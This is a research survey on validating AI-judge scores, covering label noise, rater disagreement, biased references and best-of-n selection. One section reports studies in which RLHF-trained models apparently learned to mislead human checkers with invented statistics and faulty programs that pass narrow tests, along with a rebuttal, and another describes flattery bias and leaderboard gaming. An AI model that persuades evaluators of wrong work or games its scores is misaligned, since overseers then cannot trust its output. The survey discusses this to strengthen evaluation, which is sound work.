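All of these calculations assume that each answer has one correct label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that many items have several, because reasonable people interpret the instructions differently, and gives examples from ratings of toxicity, helpfulness, factuality and relevance. If half of all people would rate an answer 5 and the other half 1, collecting more ratings will give a more precise estimate of the average, 3, even though nobody would give the answer that rating.

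Asking raters for reasons can help distinguish error from real disagreement. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), annotators explained each label, then judged in a second round whether each pair of label and explanation was valid. A label given for an invalid reason is an error, and several valid labels for one item are real variation. The paper also tested automatic ways to find the errors, and GPT-4 did best but was still worse than people.

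The choice of raters can change the labels too. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. On the 2,885 comparisons where each pair agreed internally, the experts and the crowdworkers gave different labels 23.6% of the time, counting a tie as a label, and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. In a second dataset, where a benchmark's authors and recruited experts had rated the same answers, the two groups picked opposite winners in 8.5% of the cases where each group was unanimous.

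Random error alone can produce such reversals, so they do not show that experts and crowdworkers have different standards. Suppose the two groups were identical, with no ties, and every rater picked the worse answer 20% of the time at random. The two pairs would still name opposite winners in 11% of the cases where both pairs were unanimous. With only two experts per comparison, the data cannot show how often one pair of experts would reverse another. The distinction matters for recalibration because more labels reduce the effect of random mistakes on a recalibration map, but not the effect of different standards.

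The reversals largely cancelled out in the averages, and both groups of raters ranked the six models in each dataset in the same order. Jha warns that this was partly luck, since resampling the comparisons changed the position of at least one model 28% of the time. For ten models spread evenly over the same range, the estimated chance of such a change is 86%. Weather researchers face a similar choice between sources of observations, and Ramon warns against choosing one arbitrarily when checking seasonal forecasts.

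The three AI judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts'. The judges may share the crowdworkers' standards, but the gap could also arise if the crowdworkers' labels contain less random error than the experts' labels do. Either way, a team that reports how well its judge agrees with people should specify who those people were.

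When disagreement is real, a team can calibrate the judge to the whole distribution of people's answers. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people using 28 categories of emotion. They asked each of four models about every comment 40 times and compared the spread of its answers with the spread of people's. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

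| Correction | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.584 | 0.453 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.546 | 0.562 | 0.572 | 0.449 |
| Subtracting each category's average bias | 0.505 | 0.559 | 0.518 | 0.487 |
| Isotonic regression for each category | 0.491 | 0.518 | 0.500 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression improved three models by 12% to 14% but slightly worsened Qwen3-8B, which had started closest to people. A much smaller model trained on the dataset reached 0.299. Variation in the models' answers correlated only weakly with disagreement among people (0.20 to 0.24), so a correction fitted to those answers has little information about which comments divided people.

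Some of the remaining gap comes from having so few raters. If people are evenly split between two emotions and three of them label a comment, even a perfect prediction diverges from their labels by about 0.09 on average.

### Repeated ratings and Dawid–Skene estimation

The simplest way to reduce random error is to have several raters judge each answer. If three raters each err independently on 10% of answers, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. An evaluator with a true accuracy of 0.90 then appears to score 0.88, compared with 0.82 when measured against a single rater.

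If errors average zero, however, it is better to use a fixed number of ratings to cover more answers than to rate the same answers repeatedly. In the earlier case, quality and error each have a variance of 1 among answers with the same judge score. Rating 300 of these answers once each gives an average with a variance of 2/300, while rating 100 of them three times each gives a variance of 4/300.

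A team needs to have some answers rated more than once to measure random error. For ratings on a scale, the error variance is half the average squared difference between two ratings of the same answer. For yes-or-no labels, if two raters each mislabel a share *ε* of answers at random, they disagree on a share 2*ε*(1 − *ε*), so 18% disagreement means that each mislabels 10%. Both calculations assume that errors are independent and that each answer has one correct rating or label.

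Raters are rarely equally accurate. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, estimates each rater's error rates without known correct answers. It usually starts from the majority vote and estimates how often each rater gives each verdict on answers of each presumed class. It then recalculates the probability that each answer belongs to each class, giving more weight to the more reliable raters. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

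The information comes from the pattern of agreement. If raters 1 and 2 have accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, the same on good and bad answers, and they err independently, they agree on a share *A*₁₂ of answers, where

2*A*₁₂ − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1).

Three raters provide three such equations, enough to solve for their three accuracies. If rater 1 agrees with each of the others on 66% of answers, and the other two agree with each other on 58%, then rater 1 is 90% accurate and the others are each 70% accurate. If half of all answers are good, an answer that rater 1 approves and the other two reject has a 62% chance of being good, although a majority vote would reject it.

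The Dawid–Skene model sorts answers into a fixed set of classes. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes a rival method, points out that this model is wrong when quality varies continuously, as the quality underlying most five-point ratings probably does.

### Errors that raters share

Both remedies fail when raters make the same mistakes. If everyone accepts the same confident but false claim, the average of ten ratings is as wrong as one. Dawid–Skene can do even worse, because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose the two raters with 70% accuracy always give identical verdicts, while rater 1 still agrees with each of them on 66% of answers. The equations then imply that the two weaker raters are perfect and that rater 1 is only 66% accurate.

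The loss from shared errors can be large. If the errors of *k* raters have an average correlation of *φ*, the raters are equivalent to about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent raters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the label chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent raters. Human raters on the same task were equivalent to 5.8.

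The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Across four datasets, Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives shared training data and model families as reasons to expect AI judges' errors to be correlated. A team that adds AI judges to its human raters before running Dawid–Skene therefore risks producing reference labels that repeat the judges' shared errors.

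Some of these shared errors may be legitimate readings that most people happened not to choose. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that judges agreed more with one another than with human labels. It lists shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but its data could not distinguish between them.

### Adjudication and expert gold sets

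In adjudication, raters discuss the answers on which they disagreed, or a senior expert decides. This focuses effort on answers where at least one label is in doubt. If two raters each err independently on 10% of answers, they discuss 18% of the answers and miss the 1% on which both were wrong. If they tend to make the same errors, they are both wrong more often, and nobody reviews those answers.

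*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate procedure at the company Forum AI. Senior experts explain their verdicts on real AI output, and staff turn the explanations into written standards. Other experts then apply the standards to build a gold set (answers with carefully checked labels). A senior expert settles individual disagreements, and the team rewrites any standard that keeps causing them.

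This procedure assumes that most disagreement comes from unclear standards. Goldfarb and colleagues allow for cases where reasonable experts differ. They refer these to a larger group, which decides by majority vote if it cannot agree. The vote produces a label for every answer, but a map fitted to those labels treats a 6–5 decision like a unanimous one. A team could also record the vote shares and fit the map to them instead of the labels.

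### Correcting for known error rates

A gold set can also show how often ordinary raters err. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to the raters, using their error rates instead of the judge's. A team can also apply the correction to each point of an isotonic map. With 10% random flips, 0.82 becomes (0.82 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.90 again. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that the average error rate in each part of the scale is enough, so the team does not need to know which labels are wrong. But raters may err more on difficult answers, which may cluster around the judge's middle scores, so one rate for the whole scale can be wrong.

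The result is sensitive to the assumed flip rate. If raters actually flip only 5% of labels, a true 0.90 appears as 0.86, and correcting for 10% flips gives 0.95. Dividing by 0.8 also raises the variance by 56%, and uncertainty in the error rates, which depends on the size of the gold set, adds more.

Correcting a judge's measured error rates for noisy labels also requires assuming that the judge's errors are independent of the raters' errors, given the true answer. If a confident tone misleads both the judge and the raters, the judge will look more accurate than it is, and correcting for random label flips will not reveal the problem.

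Many methods still treat human labels as the truth. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether a system's failure rate is below a set limit. They estimate how often the judge catches failures and how often it raises false alarms, and allow for the uncertainty in both estimates. But their statistical guarantee applies only to failures as the raters define them. If raters miss a fifth of all failures and never raise a false alarm, a system that fails 31% of the time has a failure rate of just under 25% in their labels, so it could pass a 25% limit. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that subjective tasks such as safety may require treating the true label as unknown.

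### Labelling 120 customer-service episodes

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, November 2026) shows how much work goes into a careful set of reference labels. Im ran AI agents through 2,160 simulated airline and retail requests from the benchmark tau2-bench. An AI judge gave the same verdict twice on 98% of episodes but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56%. Two people then labelled 120 episodes to find out whether the judge or the benchmark's scoring was right.

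Im drew the sample from groups defined by setting and by how the automatic evaluators had disagreed, and recorded the weights needed to represent all 2,160 episodes. The annotators saw the company policy, the conversation and the agent's changes to the database, but not which model had acted, the benchmark's answer or any evaluator's verdict. Working separately, they answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had complied with the policy, and whether it had been right to change the data or leave them alone.

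| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Request handled correctly | 84% | 0.69 |
| Policy followed, first round | 65% | 0.32 |
| Policy followed, second round | 74% | 0.31 |
| Right decision about changing data | 75% | 0.48 |

Because agreement on policy was low, the annotators met once, as planned, and agreed to judge compliance by the state at the end of the conversation. They then relabelled that question separately. Raw agreement rose but kappa did not, because both annotators answered yes more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. The new rule also changed the target quality, since violations that the agent later corrected no longer counted.

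The annotators then settled 80 remaining disagreements across 62 episodes, wrote down a reason for each decision, and kept the original labels. During these discussions they added another rule, which affected seven episodes. One annotator was the study's author and the other a colleague, so they may share errors that would not show up in their agreement rate.

Even so, the labels are enough to settle some questions. In 40% of episodes, after weighting, the judge passed an agent that the annotators said had mishandled the request, while the reverse happened in only 2%. The judge also passed all 11 episodes in which the annotators confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change to the data. Random label errors are unlikely to produce such a one-sided pattern.

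The policy labels support much weaker conclusions. A rule that always answers "compliant" matched 69% of them, and none of the four automatic evaluators that Im compared did better. Label noise alone probably doesn't explain this. If the annotators were equally accurate and erred independently, their 74% agreement implies that each was right about 85% of the time, so a good evaluator could do much better than 69%. But when Im left out the labels settled by discussion, the ranking of the evaluators changed on policy but not on the other two questions.

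## Reference judgments that are biased or can be gamed

If all the raters share a bias, recalibration passes it on to the corrected scores, and the usual checks show nothing wrong.

### The gap between reference and target

Let *Q* be an answer's target quality, *H* its reference judgment and *s* its corrected score. If the scores are calibrated, E[*H* | *s*] = *s*, so

E[*Q* | *s*] − *s* = E[*Q* | *s*] − E[*H* | *s*] = E[*Q* − *H* | *s*].

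When calibration is exact, a corrected score equals the average reference judgment of the answers that receive it. Among those answers, the score's average error against quality, *Q*, therefore equals the average gap between *Q* and the reference judgment. A larger anchor set makes the calibration more exact but does not reduce this gap. A reliability diagram does not include *Q*, so it can look perfect however large the gap is.

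Suppose raters give long answers 0.5 points more than they deserve, and the judge gives them 0.8 points more. Both score short answers correctly.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target quality | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Raw judge score | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Human rating | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Corrected score, using length | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The correction takes 0.3 points off long answers. Every point in the diagram now lies on the diagonal, and the remaining 0.5 points count as quality. A company that compares a terse system with an equally good verbose one will find the verbose system 0.5 points better.

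As described earlier, a map that uses only the judge's score also treats long and short answers alike. Suppose half the answers with a judge score of 3.8 are long ones of quality 3.0 and half are short ones of quality 3.8. The map assigns them all their average rating, 3.65. That is 0.25 above their average quality, but 0.65 too high for the long answers and 0.15 too low for the short ones.

### Two consistent panels that disagree

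Teams often decide whether to trust their raters by measuring how well the raters agree with one another. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows how little such agreement can reveal. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan compared both panels with an AI judge, Qwen2.5-32B.

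| | Experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the judge | 0.43–0.61 | 0.03–0.07 |
| Reliability of the panel's average (1 = no random error) | 0.71–0.96 | 0.82–0.83 |
| Variation explained by which system wrote the summary | 18–34% | about 1% |

The expert and crowdworker panels both pass a reliability check, but their ratings have almost nothing in common. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Increasing the judge's size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters raised its average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.

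If a team recalibrated this judge to the crowdworkers' ratings, the map would be almost flat, and the corrected scores would be well calibrated but nearly useless for comparing systems. Narayanan suggests checking how much of the variation in ratings depends on whatever the team wants to compare. In the crowdworkers' ratings, the system that wrote the summary explained no more of the variation than chance would, while the source article explained 11% to 16%.

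Raters who reward length also separate verbose systems from terse ones, so a high share would not prove that the raters measure quality. The study also does not show that the experts were right, and some of their consistency may come from having seen one another's first scores before giving their final ones.

### Tastes that raters and judges share

A bias is hardest to notice when the AI judge shares it with the human raters, because the two then agree. In the comparison of experts and crowdworkers described earlier, all three AI judges agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts. Jha first attributed this to random error in the labels, but withdrew that explanation because it implied that the judges least affected by the order of the answers would lean most towards the crowdworkers, and they leaned least. Another possibility is that developers train many models on the preferences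 of paid crowdworkers, so the judges have learned those workers' tastes. Jha could not test this without knowing the developers' training data.

People do not share all of the AI evaluators' biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared human and AI preferences on pairs of answers in which one version had an added feature. It reports that AI evaluators preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Recalibrating to these people would reduce the evaluators' preference for flattery. Reward models, which developers train to score answers, came closest to human preferences on answers with more visible structure, such as lists. If that preference is a mistake, recalibration would leave most of it in place because people mostly share it.

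### Systems that learn to persuade raters

Developers often train a model to earn high scores from a reward model that imitates human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The trained model may give better answers, or it may make wrong answers more convincing.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. For the questions, 35 people had three minutes to check each answer. For the programming problems, 10 students had ten minutes to check each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows the change in approval in percentage points, and how often people approved wrong output.

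| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong output approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct output barely changed. After training, the models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests the students wrote.

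In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit, and may explain many of the results. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. The original figures are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary training misleads people. But the ratings came from real people, and they show that approval can rise without any improvement in the work.

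The transport test would not detect this kind of persuasion. Suppose half of a system's programs are correct, and raters approve 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the faulty ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. If training raises approval of faulty programs to 48%, as in the table, overall approval rises to 69% although no more programs are correct. Corrected scores that show this 9-point gain will pass, because the test compares them with fresh ratings from the same people. Correcting for the raters' old error rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula would increase the false gain to 15 points, putting the share of correct programs at 50% before training and 65% after it.

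Recent evidence suggests that human ratings contribute less to models' flattery than researchers often assume. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three benchmarks on three small open models after each stage of training. After instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, each model's flattery score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

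Better raters alone would therefore not have stopped these models from flattering. However, some of the example answers may have come from older models already trained on human preferences. If raters do reward flattery, a map fitted to their ratings will also give flattering answers higher scores, regardless of where the system learned to flatter.

### People with a stake in the labels

Several studies above use votes from Chatbot Arena as their reference judgments, and companies promote their models with the site's rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these votes and found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

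Choosing the highest of several scores rewards luck. In one test, two identical copies of a model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The 95% margins were about ±21 points. With margins that wide, two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 identical copies would raise the published score by about 20 points.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives 50 points from 20. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the platform objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions, and that helping companies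 find their best version is part of a benchmark's purpose.

Fresh votes remove luck, as the platform says, but they do not remove bias in how users vote. If 27 versions are equally good but some flatter users more, and users reward this, the winner will probably be one of the more flattering versions, and it will still lead in new votes.

Companies can also train on the votes and prompts they collect. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts scored by an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. The experiment still shows that a model can improve a lot on one measure with little benefit on other tasks.

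Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Several members of Singh's team work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. Singh and colleagues want the platform to publish every score and limit each company to about three private versions at a time. LMArena instead promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the platform's first replies had ignored the unpublished scores, which would help outsiders see how well companies were building useful models.

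Someone with access to the labels could also change them. In an anchor set of 200, turning 14 rejections into approvals raises the approval rate by 7 percentage points, about as much as the 95% margin of error. Asking raters to confirm their verdicts may not expose the change. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. Four times each, the page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They missed 91% of these swaps, though they could no longer see the other answer. An unalterable record of the original verdicts would be a better safeguard.

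Standard accuracy checks can also miss such changes. Wu trained reward models on preference data with some labels reversed, and reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the 30% of pairs in which the answers were closest almost destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the clearest winners left most of it intact. Someone corrupting the labels could therefore do the most damage by reversing close pairs, where a reversed label also looks least suspicious.

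### Raters who copy from AI

Raters may save time by asking a chatbot for the answer. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. Among researchers with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, 60% had. Earlier studies cited in the paper estimate that about a third of crowdworkers use AI for writing tasks.

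These figures cover written answers and may not apply to ratings. But copied ratings would be harder to detect, because the researchers relied mostly on writing style and unusually fast completion, and a numeric rating has no writing style to check.

Copying makes a judge look better than it is. If a share *c* of the anchor ratings are copies of the judge's own scores, the fitted map becomes

*g*(*j*) = (1 − *c*)*g*₀(*j*) + *cj*,

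where *g*₀ is the map that honest ratings would give. If the judge is one point too lenient and 30% of the ratings are copies, the correction removes only 0.7 points. Copies from another model with the same bias have a similar effect.

People who openly review AI suggestions can distort the reference in the same way. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 people labelled the themes in quotes from community discussions. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them applied it. Without suggestions, people applied 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. People who saw GPT-4's labels first applied 81% to 87% of them, and disclosing that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

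GPT-4's measured performance rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect, when it was scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same. The share of its labels that all five people applied rose from 8% to as much as 38%. A team that judged its reference by agreement among raters would therefore have preferred the assisted labels. Some of the suggestions may have been improvements, since the unassisted labels were not necessarily right. But the experiment had no independent check, and people's agreement with suggestions they have just read is poor evidence that those suggestions are correct. Reviewing the suggestions also did not save time.

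### Defending the reference

Biased reference ratings bias every correction fitted to them, as does a rain gauge that catches too little in strong wind. A comparison with a better gauge can remain useful for years because rain does not adapt to the gauge. But AI developers adapt their systems to the ratings, so a team has to keep measuring the gap between ratings and quality.

An easy precaution is to hide from raters which system wrote an answer. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings of AI models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. In the same study, three people scored a sample of users' work without knowing which model had helped, what the users had been led to expect, or how the AI judge had rated it. The judge scored work done with GPT models 0.29 points higher than work done with Claude models, while the blind raters scored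 it only 0.12 points higher. Blinding does not remove a preference for long or confident answers, however, and some raters may recognise a model by its style.

Outcomes that a team can check leave less room for persuasion. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their output was correct. Those models gave more correct answers, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. But many tasks have no such check, and a quick check may be too narrow. The programming reward in the main experiment used only the two easiest tests for each problem, while the benchmark averaged 34 per problem. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the human evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The program the model wrote before training passed 58% of them.

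Some judgments can be checked against later outcomes. A software team can see whether a change that reviewers approved had to be reversed within a month, and a hospital can compare a diagnosis with later test results. Such outcomes are harder to influence with persuasive writing, but by the time they are known, the team may have replaced both the judge and the system being judged. The outcomes may also have other causes, such as a later change that broke the software. And if the team only sees outcomes for answers that people accepted, it cannot tell how many good answers they rejected.

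Expert audits can measure the gap directly. A system's average quality is

E[*Q*] = E[*s*] + E[*H* − *s*] + E[*Q* − *H*].

The ordinary anchor set estimates the second term, and an audit estimates the third. In the audit, experts re-rate a random sample of the answers that ordinary raters have scored. If the differences between expert and ordinary ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 audited answers give a 95% margin of about ±0.2 points, which is enough to detect the half-point bias in the long-answer example.

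High-scoring answers deserve extra audits because answers that mislead both the judge and the raters end up among them. The team then has to weight the results by each answer's chance of selection, or report the gap for high scores only. Audits take a lot of people and time. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators worked alone for three minutes on questions about a passage, but three to five people without a time limit had determined the correct answers. Experts also have biases, so an audit measures the gap to their view of quality.

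A team can keep its anchor items secret so that developers cannot train on them. Forum AI, whose expert panels the previous section described, publishes its standards but not its test questions, to stop companies from tailoring their models to the questions. Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep about 65% of the questions fixed, so that results remain comparable over time, and to replace the rest. But outsiders then cannot check the questions for errors or favouritism. Forum AI is a company, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns of the risks when private organizations hide parts of an evaluation.

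Prompts are also hard to keep secret, because a company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt an evaluator sends. Even without the prompts, a company that gets a score for each of 27 versions can learn what the raters like.

Finally, a team can pay raters in a way that makes copying unprofitable. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that needs no correct answers. The team first asks an AI model to label the items. A rater gains credit for agreeing with a second rater on the same item, and loses credit if the first rater's verdict on one item matches the second rater's verdict on a different item with the same AI label.

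Suppose honest raters approve 70% of the answers that the AI approved, and two honest raters agree on the same answer 80% of the time. Their verdicts on two different answers match by chance 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so an honest rater's average score is 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. A rater who copies the AI approves all of these answers, so an honest rater's verdict matches the copier's 70% of the time, whether they judge the same answer or different ones. The copier's average score is therefore zero.

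The method works best if the team uses the same AI model as the raters who copy AI answers. Zhang and colleagues examined two sets of subjective labels and five models. After they allowed for the team's AI labels, honest raters still agreed more closely with one another than separate runs of the same model did. But the separate runs also agreed somewhat, so the method can detect raters who copy or guess on some items, but not every way of cheating. The researchers tested detection only on simulated cheats. The payments also reward shared tastes, since two raters who both favour long answers will agree more often and earn more.

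### When an imperfect reference still helps

A biased reference can still improve on a raw judge if the judge's bias is worse. At each judge score *j*, the average squared error is the variance of quality among answers with that score plus the square of the average error. A recalibration map cannot change the variance. With enough anchors, recalibration therefore reduces the overall squared error whenever

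average of (E[*H* | *j*] − E[*Q* | *j*])² < average of (*j* − E[*Q* | *j*])².

If the map also uses features such as length, the same comparison applies to each combination of score and features. In the example of long answers, recalibration lowers the squared bias from 0.8² = 0.64 to 0.5² = 0.25. But if the judge had overrated long answers by only 0.2 points, recalibration would have raised the squared bias from 0.04 to 0.25.

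The team cannot tell from the anchor set which case applies, because the set contains only *H*. Maia Polo and colleagues found that judges gave long answers less credit than people did. Correcting this improves the scores if the longer answers are better, but makes them worse if people merely like length. The team can help settle the question with an expert audit that compares both the raw and the corrected scores with experts' ratings. It should repeat the audit once developers have optimized their systems for the reference, because the gap may have grown.

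As with errors in the map, a gap that is the same for two systems does not affect their ranking. Suppose instead that raters overrate only the verbose system, by 0.5 points, and the judge overrates it by 0.8. If the terse system is really 0.6 points better, it is 0.2 points behind on the raw scores and 0.1 points ahead on the corrected scores. If the terse system is only 0.4 points better, the verbose system ranks first on both.

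## Choosing the answer the judge scores highest

Developers use judges to choose answers as well as to measure systems. In best-of-n selection, a system writes *n* answers to one prompt and shows the user only the one the judge scores highest. Recalibration rarely changes which answer is chosen. It can correct a team's claims about that answer's quality, but only under a condition that real prompts often don't meet.

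### The same winner with a different score

Suppose the correction applies a strictly increasing map *g* to the judge's scores. If *J*ₐ > *J*ᵢ for two answers *a* and *i*, then *g*(*J*ₐ) > *g*(*J*ᵢ), and if their scores are equal, their corrected scores are equal too. So the answer with the highest judge score also has the highest corrected score, and ties remain ties. This holds even if the map differs from prompt to prompt, for example by task, provided that all the candidates for a prompt go through the same map.

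The corrected score still matters when a decision depends on its value. For example, a support chatbot might send its best answer only if people would rate it at least 4 on average, and otherwise pass the customer to a member of staff. If the best of eight answers has a raw score of 4.6 and the map turns that into 3.7, it is still the best of the eight, but the chatbot should not send it.

Some corrections do change the winner. Isotonic regression can create ties, as it did for judge scores of 5, 6 and 7 in the worked example. If three candidates have those scores, a team using the raw scores would pick the one with a 7, while a team using the corrected scores would have to pick at random. A team can avoid this by choosing with the raw scores and reporting the corrected one. If a straight-line or Platt fit has a negative slope, the judge's lowest-scoring answer would win. Correcting several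 judges separately and then averaging them, as the Johannesburg team did, can also change the order, because each judge's correction curve stretches a different part of the scale.

Corrections that use features of the answer, such as its length, can also reorder candidates. Landesberg (2026) tested this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using five judges and 500 prompts with four candidates each. The main measure was recovery, the judge's improvement over a random choice as a share of the improvement from always choosing the best answer. Isotonic correction lowered recovery by only 0.3 percentage points on average. Adding length raised recovery by 2.6 points, but the judges' accuracy on pairs they scored differently fell by 3.7 points.

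Landesberg explains that length breaks ties without regard to quality. That cannot fully explain the gain in recovery, because the uncorrected procedure already broke ties at random, and replacing one random choice with another would not raise recovery. Either length carried a little information about quality or the gain was luck. The lower accuracy may mean only that pairs the judge had tied are harder to decide.

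### The winner's curse

The answer with the highest score is likely to be good, but also likely to have been scored too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper, and auction researchers know it as the winner's curse. The Effective Altruism Forum's article *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each gets an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it will be disappointed by that much on average. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced some incorrect simulation results but did not change that conclusion.

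Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives the size of the effect when candidates do differ. Suppose that true quality and the judge's errors both follow bell curves, and that quality accounts for a share *λ* of the variance in scores. The highest of *n* scores is on average *m*ₙ standard deviations above the mean, where

*m*ₙ = *n* ∫ *z* *φ*(*z*) *Φ*(*z*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*z*,

and *φ* and *Φ* are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The winner's true quality is only *λm*ₙ above the mean. The table uses *λ* = ¼, with all figures in standard deviations of the judge's score.

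| Candidates | Winner's score above average | Winner's true quality above average | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.44 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.63 | 1.88 |

Generating more candidates keeps improving the highest-scoring answer, but the overstatement in its score grows three times as fast as its quality. With 16 candidates, always choosing the best answer would gain 0.88, and choosing by the judge's score gains half of that. In this model, that fraction always equals the correlation between score and quality, which is √*λ*, or 0.5 here.

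Averaging several judges raises *λ* but doesn't remove the biases they share. In Arbuzov's example with 20 equally good models, a single judge overrates the one it scores highest by 2.09 in log odds. Averaging ten judges reduces this to 0.66 if their biases are unrelated, but only to 1.07 if their biases correlate at 0.9. A team has to estimate *λ* from reference judgments, because measuring only how much a judge's scores vary when repeated would count its consistent biases as quality.

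### When a correct map removes the curse

A recalibration map already makes the necessary deduction. In the model above it is

*g*(*j*) = E[*H* | *J* = *j*] = *μ* + *λ*(*j* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the average score. A winner that scores 1.77 above average gets a corrected score 0.44 above average, which is its true expected quality. Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian adjustments of this kind as the cure for disappointment.

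The map is fitted to ordinary answers, so it is not obvious that it should be right for winners. It is right if, for every candidate *i*,

E[*H*ᵢ | *J*₁, …, *J*ₙ] = E[*H*ᵢ | *J*ᵢ] = *g*(*J*ᵢ).

In words, once we know a candidate's own score, the other candidates' scores add no information about its quality. Because the scores determine the winner, apart from random tie-breaks, knowing that candidate *i* won adds no information either, and its expected reference judgment is still *g*(*J*ᵢ). Over many prompts, the winners' average corrected score then matches their average reference judgment.

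Even if this condition holds, the team may have too little data at high scores, where it needs the map most. With 16 candidates, half of all winners score in the top 4.2% of answers. An anchor set of 200 random answers contains only about eight that high, and they lie at the top end of the curve, where isotonic regression tends to overestimate.

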